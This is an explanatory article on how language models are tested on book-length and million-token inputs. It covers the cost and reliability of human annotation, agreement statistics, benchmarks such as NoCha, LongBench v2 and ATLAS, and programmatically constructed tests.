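# Testing language models on inputs too long for people to review

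## What a long-input test consists of and why length is a problem for reviewers

A long-input test measures how well a language model uses a text at least as long as a book. The tester gives the model the text and a question, then compares the reply with an answer the tester believes is correct. Developers and researchers run these tests because a model that accepts a long text may still use it badly. Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of the technical documentation for its Claude models, warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the input grows, an effect called "context rot". A test can measure that effect only if its own answers are right, and it is hard for anyone to be sure of that when the input is so long.

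### Tokens and context windows

Language models process text in tokens, which range from a single character to a whole word. Moonshot AI's *Model Pricing*, which covers its Kimi models, gives "word" as an example of a single token and "antidisestablishmentarianism" as one of a word that splits into several. In English, a token averages about three quarters of a word.

That ratio is approximate because developers use different tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens). Google's *Understand and count tokens* equates 100 tokens with 60 to 80 English words. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) describes NoCha, a test built from true and false claims about 67 novels. The novels averaged 98,587 words and 127,324 tokens, or 0.77 words per token. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a million tokens hold about 555,000 words on the company's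 current tokenizer, compared with about 750,000 on older ones. The average NoCha novel would come to roughly 178,000 tokens on the current tokenizer.

A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can process at once, and developers usually count both the input and the reply towards it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model and a maximum input of 922,000. The remaining 128,000 tokens equal the maximum length of a reply.

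At the end of 2026, the leading developers offer models with context windows of about a million tokens. Anthropic lists a million for Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Moonshot AI offers 1,048,576 tokens across its K3 series. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) states a window of up to a million. AI Toolbox (2026), a third-party vendor, reports 1,048,576 for the newer Gemini 4 models.

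Some models have larger windows, but testers do not always use them fully. In *HELM Long Context*, a public leaderboard from Stanford, Mai and Attia compared ten models with windows of 300,000 to 10 million tokens. They limited inputs to 128,000 tokens so that each would fit every model. For a model with a million-token window, this leaves about seven eighths of the window untested.

### The parts of an item

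An item consists of a test question, its input text, and its answer key, which is the answer the test treats as correct.

In an invented example, the input text is a whole novel in which a village doctor named Pell loses his post because of a forged letter. The question is "Who forged the letter?" and the answer key is "Pell's sister". The model under test replies "Margaret Pell, on the mayor's instructions", and somebody has to grade that reply.

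A test of this kind normally needs people for four tasks. Someone has to write the question and know the book well enough to be sure the question has only one answer. Someone has to set the answer key, and a second person should check it against the book. Finally, someone has to grade the reply, which in this case shares only the surname Pell with the key. A grader who knows that Margaret is the sister will accept the name but must still decide how to grade the part about the mayor. If the novel never mentions any instructions, the reply is partly right and partly invented, and the key doesn't help the grader score it.

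The people who write and check items, paid or volunteer, are called annotators, and their mistakes affect the scores. Suppose the sister confesses in chapter 12, but chapter 40 reveals that she did so to protect her son. The key "Pell's sister" is then a label error, meaning an answer key that is wrong or indefensible. A model that used the whole book would answer "her son" and lose the point, while one that used only the first 12 chapters would get it.

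A simple program can grade some replies if their format is strict enough. Several of the tasks Mai and Attia chose work this way. For multiple-choice questions about the plot of a novel, the program checks whether the model picked the right option. For short factual answers, it searches the reply for the expected string. For summaries of a novel, it computes ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words the reply shares, in the same order, with a reference summary. ROUGE-L is by far the weakest of these checks, because two good summaries of the same novel can have few phrases in common.

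### How long the reading takes

Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute and fiction at 260. At 0.77 words per token, a million tokens make 770,000 words. Reading them at the non-fiction rate would take about 54 hours, or a week and a third of full-time work, without time for breaks, notes or rereading.

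The time needed to read a million tokens depends on reading speed and the tokenizer, but it remains impractical for a reviewer across the likely range. Most adults read non-fiction at between 175 and 300 words a minute, so they would need 43 to 73 hours. With Anthropic's current tokenizer, a million tokens hold fewer words, and an average reader would need about 39 hours, which is still a working week.

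The novels in the table come from NoCha. The range for code comes from the *ATLAS* benchmark (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), whose code inputs start at 32,000 tokens because a whole repository can't be meaningfully shortened below that. The logs come from an AI agent, a model that works through a task in many steps and leaves a record of each. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens in long-running tasks. For illustration, the last row assumes an agent that produces one million tokens of logs a day for 22 working days.

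| Text | Tokens | Words | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average novel in NoCha | 127,000 | 99,000 | 6 hours |
| Longest novel in NoCha | 336,000 | 257,000 | 17 hours |
| Code repository | 32,000 to 1 million | 25,000 to 770,000 | 2 to 54 hours |
| Full window of a million tokens | 1 million | 770,000 | 54 hours |
| One month of agent logs | 22 million | 17 million | 1,190 hours |

The reading times for code and logs are probably too low because they are based on the rate for ordinary prose, four words a second, and few people can follow an error trace that fast.

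Length is a problem for reviewers mainly when the input is text. A person reads about five tokens of prose a second, while Google converts each second of audio into 32 tokens and each second of high-resolution video into about 300. An hour-long video lecture can therefore fill a million-token context window, but a reviewer can watch it in an hour.

A reader who has finished a long text can write many questions about it, which spreads the 54 hours of reading over all of them. But the results of a hundred questions about one text may depend on that text's style or subject. Reading a hundred different million-token texts once each would take about 5,400 hours, or 135 working weeks. Having a second reader check the answer keys would double that.

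### Questions about one passage and questions about the whole

How much of this reading a reviewer has to do depends on the question. One passage is enough to answer a local question, such as "In which town does Pell open his new practice?" The annotator who writes the item can record the evidence span, the passage that supports the answer, so that the reviewer can go straight to it. Reading the 500 words around that span takes two minutes, whether the input is ten pages long or three thousand.

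Even then, the reviewer has confirmed only that the passage supports the answer key. An answer based on the false confession in chapter 12 would pass this check. The risk is small for most plain facts, and a good annotator avoids questions whose answers a later chapter might overturn.

A global question is one that a reader can answer only by combining evidence from many distant parts of the input. The clearest case is a claim that something never happens. Suppose the question about a novel is "Does Pell ever find out who forged the letter?" and the answer key is "No". A reviewer can show that the key is wrong by finding one passage where Pell finds out, but can confirm that it is right only by reading the whole novel. Searching for "letter" or "forged" helps a little, but the novel might convey the discovery through a silence at dinner, in a passage that uses neither word.

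Counting questions are similar. Suppose the question is "How many patients does Pell lose in the course of the book?" and the key is "seven". An annotator can list seven passages, and a reviewer can confirm that each describes a different death. This proves that there are at least seven. That there is no eighth is another claim that something never happens, and the reviewer has to read the whole book to check it.

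When people write questions about books they have read, the questions often depend on the whole book. Karpinska and colleagues asked annotators how much text a reader would need to verify 121 of NoCha's claim pairs, each made up of a true claim and a false one about the same event or character. One or two sentences were enough for 12.4% of the pairs, and a single longer passage was enough for another 39.7%. The remaining 47.9% required reasoning over the whole book. The sample covers only eight novels, and NoCha was designed to include claims that draw on the whole story, so the share requiring the whole book would be lower in a test of plain fact-finding. A test limited to claims that reviewers can check by looking up a passage would exclude nearly half of these pairs.

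### Measuring agreement between reviewers

When nobody can be certain of the right answer, testers often ask two people to judge the same items separately and measure how often they agree. The raw percentage of agreement can be misleading. If nearly all the answer keys are good, two reviewers who accept almost everything without looking will agree almost all the time.

Kappa corrects for this. It measures agreement between raters after allowing for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level that chance alone would produce. The formula is

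κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose that reviewers A and B each check the same 100 answer keys, with these results:

| | B accepts | B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 85 | 5 |
| A rejects | 5 | 5 |

The two reviewers agree on 90 of the 100 keys, so observed agreement is 0.90. Each accepts 90% of the keys and rejects 10%. If they did so at random, they would both accept a key 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both reject it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.82. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Of the 15 keys that at least one reviewer rejected, both rejected only five.

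If they had agreed on 45 acceptances and 45 rejections, with the other ten keys split evenly as before, raw agreement would still be 90%, but chance agreement would fall to 0.50 and kappa would rise to 0.80. Some researchers, including Karpinska and colleagues, instead report Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that also handles more than two raters. Values of 1 and 0 mean the same for alpha as for kappa.

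Neither measure shows that the raters are right. Two reviewers who both go straight to chapter 12 will agree, wrongly, that Pell's sister forged the letter. Length makes such shared errors more likely, because both reviewers will be tempted to take the same shortcut when it saves them days of reading.

### Three jobs for programs and models

Since people cannot do all of this reading, testers use automated supervision, which means using programs or models in place of people. The three jobs to hand over are writing items (including the answer key), checking them, and grading replies.

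The amount of reading varies a lot between jobs. A program that plants a fact in a long text already has the answer to a question about that fact, so it doesn't need to read anything. A model that checks a local question against its evidence span reads about a page. Grading can also take little reading when the answer key is good. A judge model, which is a language model that grades another model's reply, then only has to decide whether "Margaret Pell" and "Pell's sister" are the same person. But it needs to read the whole novel to grade a summary of it without a reference.

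Global questions about real documents are the difficult case because a model that writes or checks the answer key must be reliable over a million tokens, which is the ability the test is supposed to measure. If that model tends to overlook events in the middle of a long text, its keys will omit them, and a tested model with the same weakness will score well.

People can look for such errors with an audit, in which they carefully check a sample of items or grades to estimate the error rate of the whole set. Auditing 100 items with local questions takes a little over three hours at two minutes each. When the question is global and the text fills the window, auditing the first item alone takes about 54 hours.

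## What people can and cannot annotate in very long texts

People can write good questions about a book-length text at modest cost if they have already read it. The best-documented example is NoCha, a test that uses true and false claims about novels. Karpinska and colleagues collected its 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 books for $3,330. The method works well for novels, but it depends on people having read the texts without being paid to, which hardly anyone has done for other kinds of long document.

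### Annotators who already know the book

Karpinska and colleagues recruited 23 annotators, 18 through the freelancing site Upwork and five as volunteers, and asked which recent books they had read, rather than starting from a list of books. Of the 67 books, 63 came out in 2023 or 2024. The other four are out-of-copyright classics, such as *The Great Gatsby*, which the researchers could release as a public sample.

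For each pair, the annotator wrote a true claim about an event or character, changed it to make a false one, and explained the difference. The example on NoCha's website comes from *The Tainted Cup*, a mystery novel. The true claim is that the character Nusis, despite her skill, can't work out what type of portal a certain key opens, and the false claim is that she can. The annotator explains that the "key" is really the cure for a poison, which is why she fails. A model wrote one of the two claims in about 30% of the pairs, partly because annotators practised by writing true counterparts to a model's false claims.

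The model under test receives the whole book and one claim at a time, and it scores a point only if it labels both claims in a pair correctly. Random guessing scores 25%. OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best model in the 2024 paper, labelled 77.5% of the true claims and 75.9% of the false ones correctly, but got both right in only 55.8% of pairs. If its two labels had been unrelated, it would have been expected to get both right in 58.8% of pairs (0.775 × 0.759). A model that understood an event would usually get both claims about it right, so many of GPT-4o's correct labels probably owed little to understanding. The researchers read its explanations for 69 correct labels and found errors in 15 of those explanations.

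Those scores are out of date. *CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview led the NoCha leaderboard in early 2025 with 67.4%. Later that year, *PRELUDE* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reported that models had largely solved NoCha's public sample. Models have improved a lot since then. Kimi K3 scores 88.7% on Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1*, a different test with documents of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens.

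The answer keys have proved more reliable than the scores. Karpinska and colleagues had second readers label 152 claims about six of the books without seeing the keys. These readers agreed with the original annotators on 148 claims, a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.96.

*NovelQA* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2025) also relies on familiar books. It contains 2,305 questions about 89 English novels averaging more than 200,000 tokens. The annotators, mostly university students of English literature, picked novels they knew and wrote 20 to 30 questions about each, with answers and supporting evidence. They wrote half the questions from templates, which the researchers had designed after testing where models went wrong and reading about fifteen books on narrative theory. For the other half, they could ask anything difficult. Three of the researchers then checked everything and kept 79.4% of the questions,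 rejecting about 600 for factual errors, unclear wording, subjectivity or being too easy for models.

As a further check, students who had read the same novel answered its questions in multiple-choice form, and kappa was 0.946. They needed at most two or three hours per novel, but reading 200,000 tokens takes about ten, so they must have relied on memory and on looking passages up. This method is good enough for most questions about plot and character. It is weaker for the 463 questions about how many times something happens, because a proper check requires finding every occurrence, and choosing among four numbers is much easier than counting.

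### What the reading would have cost

Of the $3,330 spent on NoCha, about $2,800 went to writing the pairs, $285 to the second readers and $242 to the study of how much text each pair requires. None of it paid for reading the books, because most of the annotators had read them in their own time.

The 67 books average 98,587 words, or 6.6 million words in total. At the average adult reading speeds given earlier, reading them all once would take about 420 hours at the fiction rate and 460 at the slower non-fiction rate, which is probably closer for someone who has to write test questions afterwards. The annotators earned $18 to $30 an hour, so 460 hours of reading would have cost $8,000 to $14,000. This may be low, because Karpinska and colleagues estimate 8 to 10 hours or more for an average book, which adds up to at least 540 hours. Paying a second person to read every book would double the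 cost.

The total also leaves out supervision by two of the researchers, who each spent about 160 hours corresponding with annotators, reviewing claims and proofreading. Together, they spent two or three times as long on this as the annotators spent writing the 1,001 pairs, which took 100 to 170 hours at 6 to 10 pairs an hour. If reading and supervision had both been paid at the annotators' rates, NoCha would have cost $17,000 to $27,000, five to eight times the published figure.

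This is still affordable for a large laboratory, but cost becomes a problem when the text fills a modern context window. Reading a million tokens takes 54 hours, which would cost $970 to $1,620 before anyone wrote a question. An annotator can't spread that cost over hundreds of pairs, because good ones became much harder to write after the first 10 to 15 per book. With 15 pairs per text, the reading alone would add at least $65 to the price of a pair, compared with the $3 to $5 that NoCha's annotators received. All of the reading would have to be paid for, because people don't read a month of agent logs for pleasure, as they do long novels.

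### Reviewers with fifteen minutes per question

Bai, Tu and colleagues (2024) built *LongBench v2* to cover more kinds of text. They hired 97 annotators who held or were studying for degrees at leading universities, and asked them to upload documents they had read or used, such as research papers, textbooks, novels, financial reports and code repositories. For each document, the annotator wrote a four-option question, the answer and the evidence for it. The test has 503 questions on texts of 8,000 to 2 million words, with a median of 54,000.

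A new question first went to three inexpensive models, GPT-4o-mini, GLM-4-Air and GLM-4-Flash. If all three answered correctly, the annotator had to make the question harder. If at least one failed, the question went to one of 24 reviewers, chosen from the annotators by subject and year of study, who tried to answer it with a search tool. If the reviewer answered correctly within three minutes, the question also went back as too easy. After 15 minutes the reviewer could give up and reply "I don't know". The reviewer saw the answer key and the evidence only after answering or giving up, and then judged whether the key was objective and correct. A question that failed five revisions was dropped.

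The automatic filter is more likely to keep a question if its answer key is wrong, because a model that answers correctly is then marked as failing. Reviewers had to catch these errors, and they rejected 4% of submissions for wrong answers. Bai and colleagues later checked 70 of the finished questions against the annotators' evidence, found 68 completely correct, and estimated an error rate of about 3%. With a sample of 70, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 10%. The check would also miss a wrong key if the passage contradicting it was outside the supplied evidence.

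Reviewers answered 53.7% of the questions correctly, and o1-preview scored 57.7%, which Bai and colleagues describe as surpassing human experts. That comparison is weak evidence of how people would score after reading the text. In 15 minutes an average reader gets through about 3,600 words, or 7% of the median document, and reading all of it would take nearly four hours. The filtering also lowered the human score by sending back questions that reviewers answered quickly. Reviewers did no worse on documents over 128,000 words (53.7%) than on those under 32,000 (47.2%). The mix of tasks differs between the two groups, but the result is consistent with reviewers searching the documents instead of reading them. By 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached 63.3% on the LongBench v2 leaderboard.

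Annotators earned 100 yuan for each accepted question, and reviewers earned 25 yuan per review. Annotators could also earn a bonus of 50 yuan for difficult questions and 20 to 50 yuan for texts over 32,000 words. The largest length bonus, about $7, applied to texts of more than 128,000 words, which take nine hours to read. It could reward someone for uploading a long document they already knew, but it was too small to pay for the time needed to read a new one.

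| Test | Items | Direct cost | Cost per item | Second person's check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoCha | 1,001 pairs | $3,330 | $3.33 | 152 claims from six books |
| NovelQA | 2,305 questions | $3,500 | $1.52 | Novels that at least two annotators knew |
| LongBench v2 | 503 questions | 100,000 yuan (about $13,700) | $27 | Every question, typically for 6 to 9 minutes |

Wages explain part of the difference in cost. NovelQA's annotators earned $5.56 to $8.34 an hour, above the local minimum wage but less than a third of what NoCha's annotators earned. LongBench v2 is the most expensive mainly because it paid for a review of every question and paid extra for length and difficulty.

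### Which texts people annotate

When annotators choose the texts, their tastes determine what the test covers. NoCha's books are nearly all novels in English, including many romances, mysteries, thrillers and fantasies. A model's score on them may not carry over to contracts or medical records. LongBench v2 is much broader, with 20 kinds of task, but it has only 503 questions, or about 25 per task on average. Of these, 14 involve comparing legal documents and 15 involve comparing financial reports. All of its texts are in English, and only 108 questions concern texts of more than 128,000 words.

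Small tests also give noisy scores. Fiction.liveBench, which the research group Epoch AI includes in its benchmark collection, has 36 questions about 30 stories, so a single question changes a model's score by nearly three percentage points.

Extending or changing a human-made test is slow. In *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) object that such a test is "frozen after annotation", so a researcher who wants to know why models fail can't lengthen the text, move the evidence or vary the question without asking people to do more work. Karpinska and colleagues have continued to add claims about new books to NoCha, covering about ten by the time they published the paper. This keeps the material fresh, but each new book needs another reader.

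Fresh material matters because models have memorised many old books, along with summaries and essays written about them. Testers have a reason to use those books anyway, because anyone may republish a book that is out of copyright. In NovelQA, 65 of the 89 novels are in the public domain. The effect of memorisation shows when testers withhold the text. On LongBench v2's questions about single documents, GPT-4o scored 48.6% with the document and 40.0% without it, where guessing would give 25%. PRELUDE tests whether models can tell if an invented backstory for a character fits a well-known novel. On a sample of its questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 68.7% right without seeing any of the book.

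Changing the names in a novel doesn't reliably stop a model from recognising it. Karpinska and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from novels in which other testers had replaced the names of the main characters and places, and it recognised the originals and identified the changes. They also point out that a model that fails a question without the text can still benefit from having seen the book in training when it is given the text. So they bought recent books and kept most of the data private, which means outsiders can't check the private answer keys for mistakes.

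### Money, expertise and attention

Testers often say that long texts are too expensive to annotate. Cost is one obstacle, but a larger budget wouldn't remove all the others.

With enough money, a tester could commission NoCha-style claims about several hundred books, pay two readers for each book, and include languages that the current annotators don't speak. This would probably work for ordinary novels, because almost any careful reader can follow one.

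Few people have the expertise to write some questions. To write a question about a large code repository as a whole, an annotator has to know how its parts depend on each other, and the few people who know that usually have other work. Bai and colleagues avoided the problem by telling annotators not to ask anything that required extensive specialist knowledge. This made review possible but excluded many questions that a lawyer or an engineer would ask a model. Even so, reviewers answered only 22% of the questions on sets of academic documents correctly, slightly less than they would have by guessing, and 44% of those on code. The time limit and the removal of easy questions partly explain these scores, so we can't tell from them how much missing knowledge mattered.

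Even people who know a text well and have been paid properly have lapses of attention. The four disagreements in NoCha's check came from two pairs. In one, the claims differed over whether a couple had been engaged for two years or three. They had been together for three and engaged for two, a detail that the book mentions once, and the second reader got it wrong. In the other, the original annotator had confused *The Great Gatsby* with the film, so the answer key was wrong, and the error was found only because someone else checked it. One bad key in 76 pairs is not enough to estimate an error rate, and the researchers note that none of the recent books had a film that could cause the same confusion. Still, the annotator knew the book better than most reviewers of long documents will ever know theirs.

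In PRELUDE, Yu and colleagues used models to invent the backstories and people to label them. Labelling each backstory took about ten minutes. The four annotators had read their books several times and could consult the text, and after training they reached a kappa of 0.78. Three other people who knew the books then labelled 100 of the items and got 82% right. The researchers found that most disagreements could be resolved, because somebody had overlooked information through tiredness after a long session or a lapse of memory. Most of the rest came from differing interpretations of a character or from something the novelist had left ambiguous, and more care would not resolve them.

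Another test, LongBench Pro, had a similar problem because people working alone left out parts of the correct answer. Omissions are a particular risk with global questions. An annotator who forgets one of Pell's lost patients has no reason to look for an eighth death, and higher pay won't help them remember it. A second reader may help, but if the first forgets a death because the novel mentions it in only half a sentence, the second could easily forget it too. These mistakes occurred in books that take a few hours or days to read. They are likely to be more common in a text of a million tokens, which is eight times as long as the average NoCha novel.

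### The case for human-written items

People who have finished a novel can write questions about what it implies as well as what it states, and cheaper methods tend to miss those implications. One true NoCha claim, about *How to Solve Your Own Murder*, is that a woman who disappeared in 1966 was pregnant with John's child. The chapters set in 1966 leave the father uncertain. Much later, in the present day, John tells the narrator Annie that he is her grandfather. Together with an earlier thread about an adopted baby, this shows that he was the father. Gemini 1.5 Pro labelled the claim false because the text never names the father explicitly. A reader who remembers both threads can easily make the connection, and would think of the question without prompting.

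Pham and colleagues compared NoCha's human-written claims with claims that models wrote from chapter outlines. The generated claims cost $0.05 each, and NoCha's cost $1.70. After training on generated claims, a small version of Meta's Llama model scored 76.0% on new generated claims but only 32.2% on NoCha. Training on one style of claim explains some of that gap. But even before training, the model scored 27.9% on generated claims and 16.5% on NoCha, and Pham and colleagues think the main reason is that human claims depend on details that outlines often leave out. Tests built by programs can be easier still. GPT-4 Turbo scored about twice as high on one such test, RULER, as on NoCha.

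Human readers also make different mistakes from the models they are testing, so an incorrect answer key is less likely to hide a model's own weakness. The reader who confused *The Great Gatsby* with its film wrote an incorrect key, but a second reader caught the error, and a model that had used the book correctly would have given a different answer.

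## Tests whose answers are known by construction

In a constructed test, a program writes the input and records the answer, so nobody has to read the text to create the answer key. The key is as certain for a million tokens as for a thousand. Researchers can also use the program's records to confirm that something never happens in the text, which a reviewer of a novel could confirm only by reading all of it.

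The text in these tests is usually artificial, which is a drawback because a model may follow an invented log perfectly and still misread a novel. Testers therefore have to check how well the scores predict performance on real documents.

### From a seed to an answer key

In an invented example, a program writes a test in which three people swap objects. The program starts from a seed, a number that fixes all its random choices. It hands out a coin, a lamp and a map. Then, for each line, it picks two people at random, writes that they swap, and updates a table of who has what.

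| Line of the input | Ana | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana has the coin, Ben has the lamp and Cal has the map. | coin | lamp | map |
| Ana and Ben swap objects. | lamp | coin | map |
| Ben and Cal swap objects. | lamp | map | coin |
| Ana and Cal swap objects. | coin | map | lamp |
| Ana and Ben swap objects. | map | coin | lamp |

The model under test receives only the first column and the question "Who has the coin at the end?" The program takes the correct answer, "Ben", from the last row of its table.

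To fill a window of a million tokens, the program writes well over 100,000 swaps instead of four. This takes a few seconds at most, and the program never has to track more than three objects. A person checking the key by hand would need at least 54 hours just to read the million tokens, and would probably lose count within the first few hours.

The same seed always produces the same log, so other testers can recreate the item. A new seed produces a log of about the same difficulty that no model can have seen in training. Testers can also change one thing at a time, such as the number of people or the amount of unrelated text between the swaps.

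Small wording choices affect what the test measures. If the lines read "Ana gives the coin to Ben", a model could skip to the last line that mentions the coin. In the version above, only the first line mentions the coin, so the model has to follow every swap that involves the person holding it.

### The main kinds of constructed test

The simplest of these tests require the model to retrieve a fact planted in unrelated text. RULER, published in 2024, extends this idea. Mai and Attia count 13 tasks in it, which cover finding facts, following chains of references, combining information and answering questions. Its planted sentences, which assign "magic numbers" to words, stand out from the surrounding essays.

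OpenAI's MRCR is harder because the planted passages resemble each other. A long conversation contains several nearly identical requests, such as for a poem about the same animal, and the model has to reproduce the reply to a particular one, for example the third. The hardest version has eight such requests. A keyword search would find all of them but wouldn't identify the third.

GraphWalks, also from OpenAI, tests whether a model can follow connections. The input is a long list of one-way links between nodes. The model must name the nodes reachable from a starting node in a given number of steps, or those that link directly to a given node. OpenAI released inputs of only two lengths, 128,000 and a million tokens. Huang and colleagues followed the published procedure to produce inputs of six more lengths for their ATLAS benchmark, which required no new annotation.

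In OOLONG, the model has to combine many facts scattered through the input, for example by counting them or finding which category is more common. The program that writes the input keeps the count as it goes, so it can't miss an occurrence as a human reader might. A wrong numerical answer earns partial credit that shrinks exponentially as the error grows. Huang and colleagues chose OOLONG over RULER's tasks of this type, which had become too easy for the leading models.

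Yang and colleagues built LongBioBench from artificial biographies to avoid planting facts in unrelated text. For each invented person, a program picks six attributes from lists and inserts them into human-written sentence templates. For example, Andrew Xavier Jimenez's hobby is collecting radio-controlled models. The text also includes biographies of other people, with their own hobbies, birthplaces and ages. Some questions ask for one attribute, while others ask the model to rank people by age or find two people with a given age difference. In another task, the program removes the relevant fact, and the model should reply that it doesn't know.

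The swapping example above is a test of state tracking, the ability to follow how things change over the course of a text. In *StateBench*, which introduces a test from the research institute Ai2, Wiggers (2026) points out that a mystery reader needs this ability to know who has the knife when the murder happens. *LEAPS* (2026) includes six state-tracking tasks, one of which involves following code files through a series of changes. The answers don't appear in these inputs, so the model has to work them out.

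StateBench itself has four levels of difficulty, which *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) describes in terms of variables in a computer program:

- At the first level, a variable never changes after it receives its first value.
- At the second, later lines can replace the value with a new one, so the model has to find the latest.
- At the third, lines can also add to the current value, and missing one addition makes the result wrong.
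- At the fourth, variables swap values, as Ana and Ben swap objects.

The program writes the hardest version first and derives the other three from it. For example, if a swap would change x from 3 to 8, that line becomes "set x to 8" at the second level and "add 5 to x" at the third. The number of variables and the positions of the changes stay the same across levels, so a difference in scores must come mostly from the type of change. The longest inputs contain 64,000 changes and exceed 900,000 tokens at the hardest level.

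Simulated conversations are less tightly controlled. LongMemEval, from 2024, has 500 questions about long chat histories between a user and an assistant. A model writes chats around facts that the testers supply, and the testers can lengthen the history by adding more chats. They know the answers in advance, but the model may omit or change a fact, so somebody has to check the chats. ATLAS uses model-generated conversations of up to a million tokens, and a tested model may score higher if it resembles the model that wrote them. Huang and colleagues used several generators to reduce this bias but could not remove it.

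When a model's reply is code, a tester can run it instead of comparing it with a written answer. LongCodeBench gives the model a real code repository of 32,000 to a million tokens. In one part, the model chooses answers to questions about how the code works. In the other, it changes the code to solve a problem, and a program checks whether the change works. No grader has to understand the repository, but a faulty change can pass if none of the checks run the faulty part.

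### Short problems in long texts

Testers can also start with a short problem that has a reliable answer and surround it with other text. The answer stays the same as long as the added text contains nothing relevant. LongReason, from 2025, does this with 794 reasoning questions, including math word problems. Each question has a short form, so testers can see whether a model fails because the problem is hard or because the text is long.

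*UNREAL* (Kinderman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2026) extended this method to 100 million tokens. It took questions and the passages that answer them from existing sets, then added random passages from Wikipedia. When the model received the whole input, accuracy fell sharply as the input grew. Beyond a certain length, processing the whole input took too much computation, so the results at 100 million tokens come only from systems that first select a few passages for the model to read. These results measure how well those systems search more than how well a model reads.

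Padded tests share the weaknesses of the original questions, including that models may remember the answers to public ones. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from different Wikipedia articles, Kinderman and colleagues found that NVIDIA's Nemotron-3.5-Lightning gave the exact answer 28.5% of the time with no passages and 64.3% of the time with only the relevant passages. A score of 30% on a padded version would therefore suggest that the model had made almost no use of the text, and even a model that ignored all the padding would score far below 100%.

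Long padding can also contain a second answer. Kinderman and colleagues drew their padding from a Wikipedia collection of 3 billion tokens, so a test of 100 million tokens includes about one in 30 of the collection's passages. If one other passage in the collection contradicts the answer key, it has roughly a 3% chance of ending up in the input. The chance of a contradiction is much higher for a question that many articles touch on.

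The order of a real document can also serve as an answer key. A program cuts a chapter into pieces and shuffles them, and the model has to restore the original order. Ada-LEval, a test from 2024, includes a task of this kind. The method works with any book and can require close attention to the plot. But two descriptive passages could often go in either order, and only the original order counts as correct. Models may also remember famous books, and page numbers left in the text by mistake could reveal the order.

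### Scores by ability and length

ATLAS, which Huang and colleagues published in May 2026, combines nine existing or adapted tests to compare 26 models. Its 6,438 items cover eight abilities. Huang and colleagues call three of these foundational: retrieval (MRCR), aggregation (OOLONG) and multi-step reasoning (GraphWalks). Four are closer to practical use: answering questions from a large collection of passages, learning a task from examples in the input, understanding code, and remembering conversations. ATLAS tests these seven at up to eight lengths, doubling from 8,000 tokens to a million. The eighth, "holistic assessment", uses LongBench v2 and Artificial Analysis' AA-LCR at their original lengths.

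For each of the seven abilities, they plot the model's score against input length and calculate the area under the curve:

AUC = Σ [(ℓᵢ₊₁ − ℓᵢ) × (sᵢ + sᵢ₊₁) / 2] / (ℓₙ − ℓ₀)

Here ℓ₀ to ℓₙ are the input lengths and sᵢ is the score at length ℓᵢ. The formula averages the scores at each pair of neighbouring lengths, weights each average by the distance between the two lengths, and divides the total by the whole range of lengths.

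Each length is double the one before, so the longest inputs dominate the result. In a test that runs to a million tokens, the scores at 256,000, 512,000 and a million get 82% of the weight. The score at 512,000 gets the most, 38%, because it is an endpoint of the two longest intervals on the curve. Suppose a model scores 90 at every length up to 128,000 tokens, then 60, 40 and 30. The plain average of its eight scores is 72.5, but its area under the curve is 50.3.

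Huang and colleagues average these results within the foundational and practical groups, then take the harmonic mean of those two averages and the holistic score. This pulls the total towards the lowest of the three. Scores of 90, 90 and 30 give 54, where an ordinary average would give 70.

The table shows the combined scores of some leading models, and of the one that lost most.

| Model | 8,000 to 128,000 tokens | 8,000 to 1 million tokens | Relative loss |
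|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.1 | 70.5 | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8 | 68.5 | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.4 | 63.2 | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 71.6 | 59.1 | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.7 | 58.2 | 21.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 64.4 | 50.5 | 21.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 39.9 | 15.8 | 60.5% |

The average loss across all 26 models was 24.3%. Both columns include the shorter inputs, so this figure doesn't compare scores at 128,000 tokens with scores at a million. The holistic score is also the same in both columns, so scores for the abilities that Huang and colleagues tested at different lengths fell further than the totals. GPT-5.2's foundational average dropped by a third, from 88.0 to 58.7.

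Some of the loss comes from models that can't accept a million tokens. When an input is too long, the testing program cuts out the middle, which may contain the evidence. GLM-4.7's score fell from 30.1 at 128,000 tokens to 7.0 at 256,000. Huang and colleagues warn that drops like this can reflect both poor use of long text and inputs that exceed the model's context window.

Extending the range to a million tokens changed the rank of 20 models, seven of them by at least two places. Some of these changes mean little. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro led Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.7 points on the shorter range, but each score has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. GPT-5.2's fall from fourth to eighth is more meaningful. It was level with GPT-5.4 on the shorter range and five points behind on the longer one. It still scored a near-perfect 98 on learning tasks from examples, but its retrieval score fell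 from 88 to 47.

Running all of ATLAS on one model takes about 1.7 billion tokens of input, which a full-time reader would need about 46 years to read. Testing only at a length of 128,000 tokens uses 14.5% as many tokens and ranks the models in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.977), but it misses the models that fail only on longer inputs.

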